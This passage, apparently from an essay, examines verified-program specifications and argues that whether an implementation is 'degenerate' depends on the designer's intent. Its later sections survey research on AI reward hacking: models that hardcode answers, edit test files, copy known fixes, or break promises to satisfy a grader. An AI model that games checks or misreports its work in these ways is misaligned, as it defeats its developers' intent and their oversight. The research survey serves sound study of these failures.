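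If the first definition did not require at least one allowed input, every vacuous specification would count as determinate. An infeasible specification requires an output that doesn't exist, so no program can satisfy it. DafnyCert considers only methods that Dafny has already verified, which rules out infeasible specifications.

To certify that a specification is determinate, the tool builds a small method around the original one, called a harness. The harness calls the method twice on equal inputs and claims that the outputs are equal. For Max it would look roughly like this:

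```
method Max_check(a1: int, b1: int, a2: int, b2: int)
  returns (r1: int, r2: int)
  requires a1 == a2 && b1 == b2
  ensures r1 == r2
{
  r1 := Max(a1, b1);
  r2 := Max(a2, b2);
}
```

It may look as if this must always succeed, since running the same program twice on the same input should give the same result. But Dafny again sees only the specification of Max, so it treats r1 and r2 as two arbitrary members of A_S(x). Verifying the harness amounts to proving that, for every allowed x and all outputs y₁ and y₂,

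if Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂.

So A_S(x) has at most one member. It has at least one because the original method satisfies the specification.

The logic is the same as in the check by Zeng and colleagues, but two real calls work better than one call and an invented value. Silva and colleagues give the example of a method that returns an array of squares. Its specification is determinate, but the older check fails because Dafny lacks the information that the invented array existed before the call, and so cannot track its contents. With two calls, Dafny has this information about both arrays. On the full dataset, the older check confirmed 453 specifications as determinate and DafnyCert confirmed 515.

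A certificate that a specification is permissive contains a witness, like the one for the ladder task: a second program M′ (`result := 0`) and an input x₀ (a single rung at height 463, with a longest step of 1). Anyone can check the certificate in three steps:

1. Dafny verifies that both the original program M and M′ satisfy the specification.
2. The compiled program confirms that x₀ meets the precondition. The ladder has at least one rung, all heights are positive and increasing, and the longest step is at least 1.
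3. Both programs run on x₀. The original finds a gap of 463 and calculates (463 − 1)/1 = 462, while M′ returns 0.

The first two steps show that 462 and 0 both belong to A_S(x₀), and the third shows that they are different. The specification is therefore permissive.

A separate validator rejects any certificate that alters the original method or its specification, or that assumes something without proof, so nobody has to trust whoever produced the certificate. DafnyCert certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically. Silva and colleagues wrote four more certificates by hand and had an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 write the other 336, at a total cost of about $90. The validator accepted all of them.

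### Results for 3,910 methods

The methods came from two benchmarks that already labelled each specification as strong or weak.

| Benchmark | Methods | Determinate | Permissive | Label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 | 618 (16.7%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 | 20 (9.2%) |
| Total | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 | 638 (16.3%) |

About 85% of the specifications in DafnyCert's sample are permissive, but this is a poor estimate of how often programmers leave gaps. Most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, where a language model first wrote a detailed specification for each task. Programs usually failed to verify against the detailed specifications, so the model also wrote incomplete ones that did verify. DafnyCert accepts only verified methods, so its sample contains many of these incomplete specifications.

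The labels in VeriEquivBench apply to whole files, so a single label can cover several methods. Silva and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 1,534 files with only one method. Of the 359 specifications labelled "strong", 252 (70.2%) were permissive, including the one for the ladder. Of the 1,175 labelled "weak", 88 (7.5%) were determinate. Two of the researchers compared ten of these 88 with their task descriptions, and all ten matched.

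These errors occurred because the label records which step of the pipeline produced the specification, and nobody had checked whether the "strong" version was stronger. For five of the ten, the "strong" version had no postcondition.

The disagreements with Dafny-Synthesis are more interesting because people assigned those labels after considering each task. In 19 of the 20 cases, they called a specification strong and DafnyCert certified it as permissive. If a task has only one right answer, such a label is a mistake, since the specification also admits a wrong answer. But the annotators were judging whether the specification captured the task, and some tasks have several right answers. For those tasks, the label and the certificate can both be correct, so the certificates alone can't show how many of the 19 labels were mistakes.

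### If one verified program is right, they all are

Determinacy does provide a strong guarantee. Suppose S is determinate, and write f(x) for the only member of A_S(x). If M satisfies S, then M(x) belongs to A_S(x) for every allowed x, so M(x) = f(x). The same is true of any other program M′ that satisfies S. Therefore

M(x) = M′(x) for every allowed x.

Some intents concern only the outputs on allowed inputs. M meets such an intent I if M(x) belongs to A_I(x) for every allowed x. Since M and M′ always return the same outputs, either both meet I or neither does, even if nobody has written I down.

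If a designer trusts one program that satisfies a determinate specification, they can trust the outputs of every other program that satisfies it. Those outputs will be right even if a language model wrote the program while looking only for the easiest way to pass the verifier.

The converse also holds, provided at least one program M satisfies S. If S is permissive, it admits at least two outputs on some allowed input x₀. The one-point patch turns M into a program M′ that returns a different admitted output on x₀ and agrees with M everywhere else, so M′ also satisfies S. M meets an intent that accepts only M(x₀) on x₀ and any output on other inputs, but M′ does not. So determinacy is exactly the condition under which no intent about outputs can separate two verified programs.

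Requiring that a specification admit only one answer constrains only the output. The farm-area specification meets this requirement, but Tan still called the model's answer a hack because of how it obtained the right number.

It also covers only allowed inputs, so narrowing the precondition can make a specification determinate without improving it. The weak specification of addition from the previous section required the sum only when both numbers were below 57. Suppose we turn that condition into a precondition:

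```
requires a < 57 && b < 57
ensures result == a + b
```

The specification is now determinate, because it no longer applies to larger numbers. But quus still satisfies it, and still returns 5 for 68 + 57 when called from unverified code. (Dafny would reject this call in verified code.) The guarantee is only useful if the precondition covers the inputs the designer cares about.

Silva and colleagues also assume that every method is deterministic, which excludes randomized algorithms. A specification for shuffling a deck of cards, for example, has to admit every order of the deck, so it can't be determinate. A program that always returns the deck unchanged satisfies this specification. The program is flawed because it never returns any other order, but a specification that only defines the set of acceptable outputs for each input can't rule that out.

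### Tasks with several right answers

Even for a deterministic program, more than one output may be correct for the same input. If someone asks for the position of a 5 in the list 2, 5, 5, 9, positions 1 and 2 are both correct, counting from 0. If someone asks for an order in which to do four independent jobs, all 24 orders are correct. A specification for either task should be permissive, meaning that it admits every correct answer.

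Programming contests often include problems with several acceptable answers. For most problems, the organisers compare a program's output with a stored answer, but for these they write a "special judge", a program that checks whether the output is valid for the given input, just as a postcondition does.

*CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark built on contest problems, reports that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems needed a special judge. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), 6 of the 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad needed one. One of those six judges checks that the program has reported the best possible value, then checks the arrangement submitted to support it. Only one value is correct, but more than one arrangement may be acceptable.

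Verified benchmarks contain such problems too. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects contest problems with specifications and proofs in Verus. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,007 problems in the September 2026 version. The benchmark's evaluation used 946 and left out the other 61, about 6%, because their outputs need a special judge. That share is much smaller than in the contest sample, but the benchmark excludes many candidate problems that Verus could not handle.

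The 61 problems have verified solutions like the rest. They are harder to grade automatically, which is a good reason to leave them out of an evaluation but doesn't make their specifications defective.

What matters is whether the specification admits the right set of outputs, however large that set is. Xie and colleagues divide this into two requirements:

- Soundness: every program that solves the problem satisfies the specification. In terms of outputs, A_I(x) is a subset of A_S(x).
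- Completeness: every program that satisfies the specification solves the problem. In terms of outputs, A_S(x) is a subset of A_I(x).

Together, these two conditions mean that A_S(x) = A_I(x) for every allowed x. Both are extrinsic because they refer to the problem description. A specification for finding any occurrence of the number 5 in a list can meet both and still admit several positions.

One of their corrections shows the other kind of permissiveness. In LeetCode problem 1276, a large burger uses four slices of tomato and a small one uses two, and each uses one slice of cheese. Given the number of slices of each ingredient, the program must return how many burgers of each size would use them all, or an empty list if no combination would. With 16 slices of tomato and 7 of cheese, the answer is one large burger and six small ones.

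The original specification allowed the program to return two numbers only if the numbers of slices were suitable. But it did not require the program to return them for all suitable numbers of slices, so it also accepted an empty list for 16 and 7. The reviewers fixed this by changing "if" to "if and only if". They initially disagreed about whether the specification needed correcting, even though it had only a few lines.

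The specifications for the burger problem and the search problem both admit more than one output for a single input, so a certificate of permissiveness would have the same form for both. But in the burger problem, an empty list is a wrong answer for 16 and 7, while in the search problem either position of the 5 is right.

### Forcing a single answer

Adding a rule for choosing among the right answers can often make a specification determinate. The search specification could require the first matching position, and the job planner's could require the order that comes first alphabetically. All verified programs would then return the same output for a given input, and the guarantee from the previous argument would apply.

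A specification that admits only one answer can reject correct programs. An ordinary binary search for 5 in the list 5, 5, 5 looks at the middle element first, finds a match and returns position 1. This answer is correct if any match will do, but it violates a specification that requires position 0. The programmer would have to write a different search, and prove more about it, to meet a requirement added only to make the answer unique.

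Some tasks include a rule that leaves only one right answer. LeetCode problem 34, for example, asks for the first and last positions of a value. But requiring such a rule in every specification would mean classifying sound specifications as faulty, and adding one to them would make some correct programs fail verification.

Determinacy also depends on how the method represents its output. Suppose a method should return the distinct numbers in a list, in any order. If it returns a list, the input 3, 1, 3 has two right answers, [3, 1] and [1, 3]. If it returns a mathematical set, there is only one, because sets have no order. Changing the return type makes a permissive specification determinate, although the task is essentially the same.

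### A single answer can be wrong

In the twentieth disagreement in Dafny-Synthesis, by contrast, the annotators had called the specification weak and DafnyCert certified it as determinate. Silva and colleagues inspected it and found both judgements reasonable. The specification allows only one behavior, but not the one in the task description. By the all-or-none result, every program that satisfies it is wrong.

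Changing the ladder task's postcondition from `result >= 0` to `result == 0` creates a similar case. The new specification is stricter and determinate, but it excludes the right answer. Any program that returns 0 satisfies it, including `result := 0`, while the original program that counts rungs fails.

| | One admitted output | Several admitted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All admitted outputs are acceptable | Max with its full postcondition | Any position of a 5 |
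| Some admitted outputs are unacceptable | Ladder with `result == 0` | Ladder with `result >= 0` |

Determinacy separates the columns, but a definition of degenerate implementations has to find the unacceptable outputs, which can occur in either column.

This matters especially when a language model writes the specification as well as the program. A model that wrote `result == 0` for the ladder task and implemented it with `result := 0` would pass the equivalence check, because its specification and program match. Zeng and colleagues therefore supplement this intrinsic check with an extrinsic one, in which a model translates the specification back into ordinary language so that the user can compare it with the original request. In their experiments, another model stood in for the user.

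### Two verified systems with room for wrong behavior

Specifications of real systems are often abstract on purpose, so that different correct implementations can satisfy them (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, *IronSpec*, 2024). When a gap turns up in such a specification, someone has to decide whether it was intended.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, describe a case in which people disagreed. They examined IronFleet, a system verified in Dafny that keeps copies of a service on several servers and makes them behave like a single machine. Clients sometimes resend a request when they get no reply, because they can't tell whether the request was lost. The network can also duplicate messages. IronFleet's servers recognised duplicates and carried out each request only once.

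But the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the check for duplicates, and the result still passed verification. If a client asks the modified service to add 1 to a counter at 5 and the request arrives twice, the counter could end at 7 instead of the 6 the client expected.

The developers confirmed that the specification didn't guarantee "exactly-once" handling, but they did not accept that this was a bug. They said they had known about it and that the application running on the service could remove duplicates itself. They had set out to prove linearizability, a standard property that means, roughly, that each operation appears to take effect at a single moment between the request and the reply. They said that linearizability, as they understood it, did not include exactly-once handling. They added a comment to the code explaining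 the specification's limits.

Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because applications generally expect such a service to handle duplicate requests and would return wrong results if it didn't. Both sides accepted that the modified program verified and that it could carry out a request twice, but they disagreed about what the service was supposed to guarantee. Requiring a specification that admits only one answer would not have been sensible either, because a service of this kind normally leaves open which of two simultaneous requests it handles first.

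Goldweber and colleagues looked for similar gaps in six other verified systems and found ten faults in their specifications. Here the systems' developers agreed that all ten were faults. IronSpec found five of them with an automatic check of how each specification uses the method's inputs and outputs. It gives one of three warnings:

- High: no postcondition depends on any input, or no postcondition restricts any output.
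- Medium: the postconditions restrict only part of the output.
- Low: the postconditions depend on only part of the input.

A high warning is strong evidence of a mistake, because people rarely want a method that may return anything. But the correct specification for the parity task, `result == 0`, doesn't mention the input and would also get a high warning, even though it allows only one answer.

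Medium warnings, which Goldweber and colleagues treat as hints, revealed four of the five faults. An output with many fields may include some that don't matter, so a person has to decide whether the unrestricted ones do.

IronSpec's other automatic method makes small changes to the specification and keeps those that make it stricter. If the existing program still satisfies the stricter version, the original specification allows something that the program never does. Suppose a search method requires every element before the returned position to be less than or equal to the target. In a sorted list, this allows any matching position, while changing "less than or equal to" to "less than" allows only the first. If the program always returns the first match, it satisfies both versions, and the tool reports the difference. The tester must then decide whether the other positions would have been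 acceptable. Goldweber and colleagues call human intuition the "final oracle" for such decisions.

Two of the ten faults were in an Amazon Web Services encryption library. The specifications of its Encrypt and Decrypt methods were so weak that a program could return a single zero byte for every input and still pass verification. The library's actual code appeared to be correct.

Requiring a single answer would be the wrong remedy for Encrypt, because secure encryption normally uses fresh random values so that encrypting the same message twice gives different results. It would be better to require that decrypting the output return the original message. This allows many outputs for each message but rules out a program that always returns the zero byte, since one fixed output can't decrypt to every message. However, Encrypt and Decrypt could still meet this requirement without keeping anything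 secret if both returned their input unchanged.

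## Why the verdict depends on what the designer wanted

A developer testing the rest of an application may want an Encrypt method that returns its input unchanged, because readable messages make the tests easier to check, but anyone who needs secrecy would not want that method. The specification, program and proof can be the same in both cases. The Max method is a smaller example of the same conflict.

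### Two designers with the same file

Suppose that two people, Ana and Ben, each have this Dafny file:

```
method F(a: nat, b: nat) returns (result: nat)
  ensures result >= a
{
  return a;
}
```

Ana wants the larger of the two numbers and forgot to write the rest of the postcondition. Ben needs to know how many bytes to reserve for a message of length a, so any number that is at least a will do. His method takes b only because the code that calls it always passes two numbers. The outputs they would accept are

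A_Ana(a, b) = {max(a, b)}

A_Ben(a, b) = {y : y >= a}

For a = 3 and b = 5, the program returns 3. Ana would reject that output, so the program is degenerate for her. It is fine for Ben, who would accept its output for every pair.

An intrinsic criterion is a function D(S, M, p) of the specification S, the program M and the proof p. All three are identical in the two files, so D returns the same verdict for both and is wrong for either Ana or Ben. This holds whether D measures program length, checks for a vacuous proof, counts admitted outputs or uses a test nobody has thought of yet.

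The argument assumes only that the same text can serve different intents. Ben is invented, but the assumption doesn't depend on him. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, describes a Dafny method, maxAbsDiff, that should return the largest difference between any two elements of a list. Its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every such difference. For the list 2, 5, 9 the right answer is 7, but the specification also allows 1,000. A program that returns 1,000 could serve someone who needs a safe upper bound but not someone who needs the largest difference. The dispute over duplicate requests in IronFleet was similar, except that the two sides actually disagreed about a single program.

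If any set of outputs counts as a possible intent, the argument applies to every verified program that has at least one allowed input, because one intent accepts everything the specification allows and another rejects the program's output on a single input. This is true even of determinate specifications, where the verified programs are either all right or all wrong, depending on the intent. However, many of these intents are ones nobody would ever have. A single pair of realistic intents that disagree about a program is enough to refute a criterion that is supposed to be right every time, but it doesn't show that such a criterion would often be wrong.

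A criterion could also give no verdict whenever the specification is permissive. That would avoid the mistake over Ana and Ben but leave both without a verdict. The criterion would still need to give a verdict on the ladder task with the postcondition `result == 0`, which is determinate and wrong.

### A definition relative to an intent

The conflict disappears if the definition takes the designer's intent I into account:

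M is degenerate relative to I if M satisfies S, but M(x) lies outside A_I(x) for some allowed x.

By this definition, `return a` is degenerate relative to Ana's intent but not Ben's, and a program that returns the true maximum isn't degenerate relative to either. Harmless rewrites, such as rewording the postcondition or adding 0 to the result, don't change the verdict, because it depends only on which outputs the program returns and which ones the designer accepts. The definition classifies the clear cases correctly, but it doesn't make degeneracy an intrinsic property of the program.

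Knowing what the designer wanted also resolves the disagreement between Bursuc and colleagues and Tan about answers like `result := 0`. If the task is to satisfy the formal specification, then A_I(x) = A_S(x) and no verified program can be degenerate. If the task is to solve the original programming problem, `result := 0` is degenerate.

A single unacceptable output is enough to meet this definition, as it is for the definition of overfitting. This definition also covers only allowed inputs, so a precondition that is too narrow can hide a fault, as it did with quus. Replacing "allowed x" with "x that the designer cares about" would fix this, but the definition would then depend on one more fact about the designer.

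### Writing the intent down

To apply the definition, someone has to know A_I. If Ana writes hers out in full, as a formula that is true exactly when she would accept y as an output for x, she can put that formula after `ensures`. The new specification S′ then has A_S′(x) = A_I(x) for every allowed x, so every program that satisfies it returns only outputs she accepts, and none is degenerate relative to I. The definition is therefore needed mainly when nobody has written the intent down completely, but a verifier cannot apply it then.

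An exception arises when a designer has a complete formula but verifies the program against a weaker one because the full proof is too hard, as happened with many of the detailed specifications in VeriEquivBench. Such a detailed specification could serve as I, and one could then search for programs that satisfy the weaker version but violate the detailed one.

Even then, someone must judge whether the detailed formula expresses what they wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the request "remove duplicates" as an example. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 it could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every repeated number, which gives 1, 3, 4. Lahiri offers a postcondition for the second reading:

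- Every element of the result appears exactly once in the input.
- Every number that appears exactly once in the input is in the result.

This formula excludes 1, 2, 3, 4, but it admits 4, 3, 1 and even 1, 1, 3, 4, because it doesn't specify the order of the result or how often each element appears. The user may or may not mind. Another formula could specify both, but someone would then have to compare that formula with the request.

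Lahiri (2024) states that no algorithm can check a specification against an intent that exists only informally, though a machine can check a program against the specification. Any formula written to capture that intent would itself need checking, until a person accepts one as good enough.

Turner (2020) describes that step in *Computational Intention*. A developer starts with a theory of what the client wants and revises it after interviews and meetings. Once the theory is stable, the developer treats it as a rule. From then on, if the program doesn't match the formula, the developer changes the program.

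Turner argues that a formula becomes a specification only when someone gives it authority over a program. The definition of the greatest common divisor of x and y as the largest number that divides both is, by itself, mathematics. A developer who writes a program to meet that definition is using it as a specification. But if you find an unfamiliar program on a piece of paper, run it a few times and guess that it computes greatest common divisors, you are using the same definition as a theory of the program. If the program returns 3 for 12 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6, the developer concludes that the program is wrong, while you conclude that your guess was wrong. So even the ordinary verdict "incorrect" depends on what someone is using the formula for.

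The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* notes that checking a specification against a client's intentions would require access to the client's mental states. It also compares two theories of what gives an artefact its function. On the causal theory, the function is whatever the artefact's physical capacities allow it to do. If an app for blocking nuisance calls starts blocking the user's own contacts, that is a new function under this theory, not a fault. On the intentional theory, it can count as a fault because the function depends on what the designer or user wanted, though the theory leaves open how a person's mental state becomes connected to a piece of software. An intrinsic criterion for degeneracy has the same problem as the causal theory. Adding the specification to the criterion doesn't help, because a degenerate program satisfies it.

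Rapaport argues in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (2019), a reply to an earlier book by Turner, that a program doesn't need a purpose. He thinks the basic form of a program is "Do A" rather than "In order to accomplish goal G, do A", since a program that performs arbitrary arithmetic for no reason is still a program. He adds that it may be logically impossible to determine which function a program is supposed to compute. Neither view helps anyone looking for an intrinsic definition, because the purpose isn't part of the program if Rapaport is right, and it comes from the people who use the program if Turner is right.

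### Why Rice's theorem is not the obstacle

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, might seem to be the real difficulty. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "returns the maximum of every pair", rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The theorem in its usual form covers programs that may run forever, and Dafny accepts only programs that stop. But a similar argument works for verified programs. Let P be any program and w any input to it, and define M(a, b) as follows:

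1. Run P on w for a steps.
2. If P has stopped by then, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the larger of a and b.

M always stops and returns at least a, so it satisfies `result >= a`. If P never stops on w, M returns the maximum of every pair. If P stops after k steps, M returns a whenever a >= k, which is wrong if b is larger than a. M is therefore degenerate relative to Ana's intent exactly when P stops on w. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is degenerate, even for this one simple intent, would solve the halting problem.

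The definition is still precise, since for any given P and w, M either is or isn't degenerate relative to Ana's intent. "M satisfies S" is also undecidable, but people still verify programs by supplying invariants and proofs for the ones they care about.

Removing the undecidability wouldn't settle the dispute between Ana and Ben either. If a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 255, there are 65,536 pairs, and a computer can run `return a` on all of them. Ana and Ben would agree about every output and still disagree about whether the program is any good.

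### Gaming and reward hacking

Definitions of gaming explicitly mention intent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face. Krakovna and colleagues remark that a specification this broad is easier to satisfy with a "degenerate solution".

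Krakovna and colleagues also say that someone testing whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given objective may be pleased with such a result, because the algorithm found a new way to do it, while someone who wants the blocks stacked will not be. These two people are in the position of Ben and Ana. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on a spectrum with a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol. That move surprised experts and was exactly what the designers hoped for. The researchers say they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of surprise.

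Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a mathematical definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the score under one function and lowers it under the other. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is worth 2 to the owner but scores 0 under the robot's reward, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both, so the pair is hackable. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair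 is not hackable, even though the reward still omits the kitchen.

Swapping the two reward functions doesn't change Skalse and colleagues' definition. They call this counter-intuitive because they set out to describe a flawed substitute for a true reward. The definition can show that two reward functions conflict, but someone has to specify which one is the true reward.

The definition also applies to models more naturally than to programs. Let J₁ be the probability that a model's program satisfies S, and J₂ the probability that it meets Ana's intent. Compare these two models:

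| What the model writes | J₁ (satisfies S) | J₂ (meets Ana's intent) |
|---|---|---|
| The true maximum 60% of the time, otherwise a program that fails S | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| `return a` every time | 1 | 0 |

The pair is hackable, and training on J₁ would favour the second model. But the pair is unhackable among single programs, because every program that returns the maximum also satisfies `result >= a`, so a degenerate program can't beat a correct program's score. Even so, `return a` is still degenerate for Ana.

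Later definitions still need the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a trained policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than that of a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. This sets a threshold for the true reward but gives no way to measure it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) again refers to the behavior the designers intended.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) varies the designer's stated intent across experimental conditions. All the prompts describe the same tricks for passing a grading script. One asks the model to use them because this will help the researchers find weak training environments, and calls doing so helpful and aligned. Another says that passing the script is the only goal, and a third forbids the tricks. Whether a given submission violates the instructions can therefore depend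 on which prompt the model received.

### Judging how someone produced the program

Perhaps gaming could be defined by how the program came about, without reference to the intended outcome. This definition has at least three versions, based on the author's actions, the author's motives and how the author found the solution.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) defines reward hacking by the model's actions. A run counts if the model hardcodes an answer or changes the test files, even if its solution turns out to be correct. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected valid solutions. Without any intervention, 85 of 360 runs (23.6%) counted as hacking, 50 for hardcoding and 35 for changing test files.

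The rule about test files works well because anyone can detect an altered task by comparing files. The rule about hardcoding works less well for judging a program's outputs. Gomez defines hardcoding as returning a canned value instead of computing a solution. `return True` is a canned value but a correct answer to Stone Game, while `return a` depends on its input but is wrong for Ana. Using the rule to identify degenerate programs would lead to the same mistakes as using the triviality tests.

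Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study something closer to motive. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they train two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about the grader and compare how the copies behave.

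They applied this to a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. When the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, the model broke an explicit promise 87% of the time in order to finish it. When the documents said the grader rewards honesty, the model did so 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This is good evidence about a model, but it can't be used to classify a program. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the developer's intent whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. A reward-seeking model can therefore write a good Max. A model can also learn to write `result := 0` because it was rewarded for it, without representing a grader at all. Ana needs to know what the program returns, regardless of why someone wrote it.

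How an author found a solution does matter when the complaint is that a program bypassed the exercise. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines tasks where a coding agent must fix a reported bug in an old version of a software project. Task builders usually copy the whole project and reset it to an earlier date, so the agent may be able to recover the known fix from its environment. The paper counts recovering the fix this way as reward hacking, even though the fix is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly objects to fixes that pass the tests but come from a process incompatible with legitimate debugging.

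The outputs in these cases can all lie within A_I(x), so the complaint must rest on a second intent, about how the program is produced. Let W_I be the set of methods the designer accepts for producing a program. A program bypasses the exercise relative to W_I if all its outputs are acceptable but its author produced it by a method outside W_I. Two people can want the same outputs and differ about W_I. A maintainer who only wants the bug fixed should be glad of a copied fix, while a researcher training a model to debug should not. The farm-area answer is the same kind of case, as is the student in the essay by Krakovna and colleagues who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework.

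*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) combines two intents, a correct final answer and complete, sound reasoning behind it, into a single true reward. A single reward is convenient for training, but someone still has to decide what reasoning a task requires. The specification, program and proof don't contain that information, and an agent that copied a fix could submit the same files as an engineer who worked it out.

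### Names, comments and likely intents

In practice, Ana's method would probably be called `Max` and have a comment. Such clues make some intents much more likely than others. Suppose that of 1,000 people who write a method called `Max` with the postcondition `result >= a`, 990 want the maximum. A judge who always calls `return a` degenerate will be right 99% of the time without defining the term.

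This is a good reply to the claim that the verdicts are arbitrary, but it doesn't restore an intrinsic definition, because the judge is using evidence of intent. "Right in 99% of cases" makes sense only because each of the 1,000 authors wanted something that the verdict can be compared with. The judge is estimating whether an implementation is degenerate relative to what the author wanted, which is the relative definition.

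Names can also mislead. The name of the remove-duplicates task in Lahiri's 2024 study could mean keeping one copy of each number, which is what GPT-4 specified, or removing every number that has duplicates, which was the actual task.

Human judges also miss flaws in specifications. Lahiri examined 64 Dafny specifications that people had labelled by comparing them with the task, and found that at least three labelled "strong" were too weak, including the one for maxAbsDiff. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, regard language models as unreliable judges of whole specifications because a model may report that a specification matches the task when it doesn't. Their system asks a model only about single test cases that Lean cannot settle. Their view is a reason for some caution about model-scored filters like Tan's.

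### Partial records of intent

A designer can also record some of what they want in tests, reference programs or answers to questions. Lahiri's 2024 paper uses tests. For each test, its procedure replaces the method's body with code that assumes the test's input and assigns its expected output, and Dafny should be able to prove the postcondition. The procedure then changes the output, and the proof should fail. The score is the share of changed outputs that the specification rejects.

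One specification in the study was for a method that finds the elements two arrays share. It required everything in the result to be in both arrays but didn't require the result to include every shared element. On a test where the right answer was 4 and 5, it also accepted 4 alone or 5 alone. It scored 0.6, although people had labelled it "strong". With few exceptions, the specifications that people called strong scored above 0.66 and those they called weak scored below it.

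Tests can fail to match what the designer wanted. The people who prepared this dataset copied some expected outputs incorrectly, and one test had 25 as the cube of 5.

Lahiri argues in a 2026 paper that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so a tool should choose its questions carefully. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user about those. For the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it might ask whether [2, 2] is correct. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

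Asking whether 3 is an acceptable answer for 3 and 5 would distinguish what Ana wants from what Ben wants. Such questions easily settle particular cases, but they don't determine the whole intent, because any finite list of answers fits many functions, as it did with plus and quus.

Mirchev, Costea and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models*, show how much can depend on one answer. Their tool, ProofRover, adjusts a program, its specification and its tests until they agree. In their example, a Dafny method looks for the first odd number in an array and returns −1 if there is none. The specification doesn't cover that case. Mirchev and colleagues consider two possible tests for the array [2, 2, 4]:

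| Result that the trusted test expects | What the tool changes |
|---|---|
| −1 | It adds a postcondition that requires −1 |
| −3, the array's length with a minus sign | It adds a postcondition that requires this value and changes the program to return it |

The original program is right under the first test and wrong under the second. Without a test, the tool could make the program and specification agree by replacing the postconditions with `ensures true`. Mirchev and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to prevent this if a repair tool only has to make verification succeed. ProofRover therefore translates the final specification back into English for the developer to inspect.

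Ye and colleagues divide the English description into separate requirements and link each test to the ones it checks. Suppose a method should return the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. In the list [1, 2], the two numbers are tied, so a specification that accepts either answer must be missing the rule. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6% on VERINA's specification-writing task, but its tests rely on a reference program for their expected outputs. If none exists, a language model may write one, and the tests then reflect the model's interpretation of the request, which may differ from the user's.

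Often the request doesn't mention the disputed behavior. *SpecGuard* (2026) tries to settle disputed test assertions in 349 software tasks by turning each issue description into a Lean specification. It certified 55.0% of runs when the issue described the disputed behavior and 32.0% when it didn't. In the second group, 56.9% of runs were inconclusive.

The rate also fell, to 17.8%, for tasks that depended on complicated algorithms, even when the issue described the behavior. *SpecGuard* attributes this mainly to the effort of writing the specification, citing a text-encoding task whose Lean specification took about 190 lines and implemented the general encoding algorithm. In an audit of 99 incorrect verdicts, 69% came from the step that matches the specification to the test, and 20% from a specification that was wrong or too narrow.

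## When a search for degenerate implementations can be called complete

A designer who can answer questions about individual outputs still has to decide when to stop asking. Some tools leave this decision to a model. In *SpecFirst* (2026), an AI agent describes how an existing program behaves so that another agent can rebuild it. No outside judge can tell whether the description covers everything the program does, so a run normally ends when the agent declares the description complete. A claim of completeness needs better support than the agent's declaration, as well as a clear statement of what the search was supposed to cover.

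### Why to search pairs instead of programs

Nobody can find every degenerate program, because if there is one, there are infinitely many. If `return a` is degenerate, so are `return a + 0` and `return a + 0 + 0`. Even if programs with the same outputs count as one, there can still be infinitely many. For example, `return a + 1`, `return a + 2` and so on all satisfy the postcondition `result >= a`, and each gives different wrong answers.

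The count becomes finite if a, b and the result of Max can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which leaves 16 possible inputs. Take the three specifications of Max from the beginning:

1. result >= a
2. result >= a and result >= b
3. result >= a and result >= b, and result equals a or b

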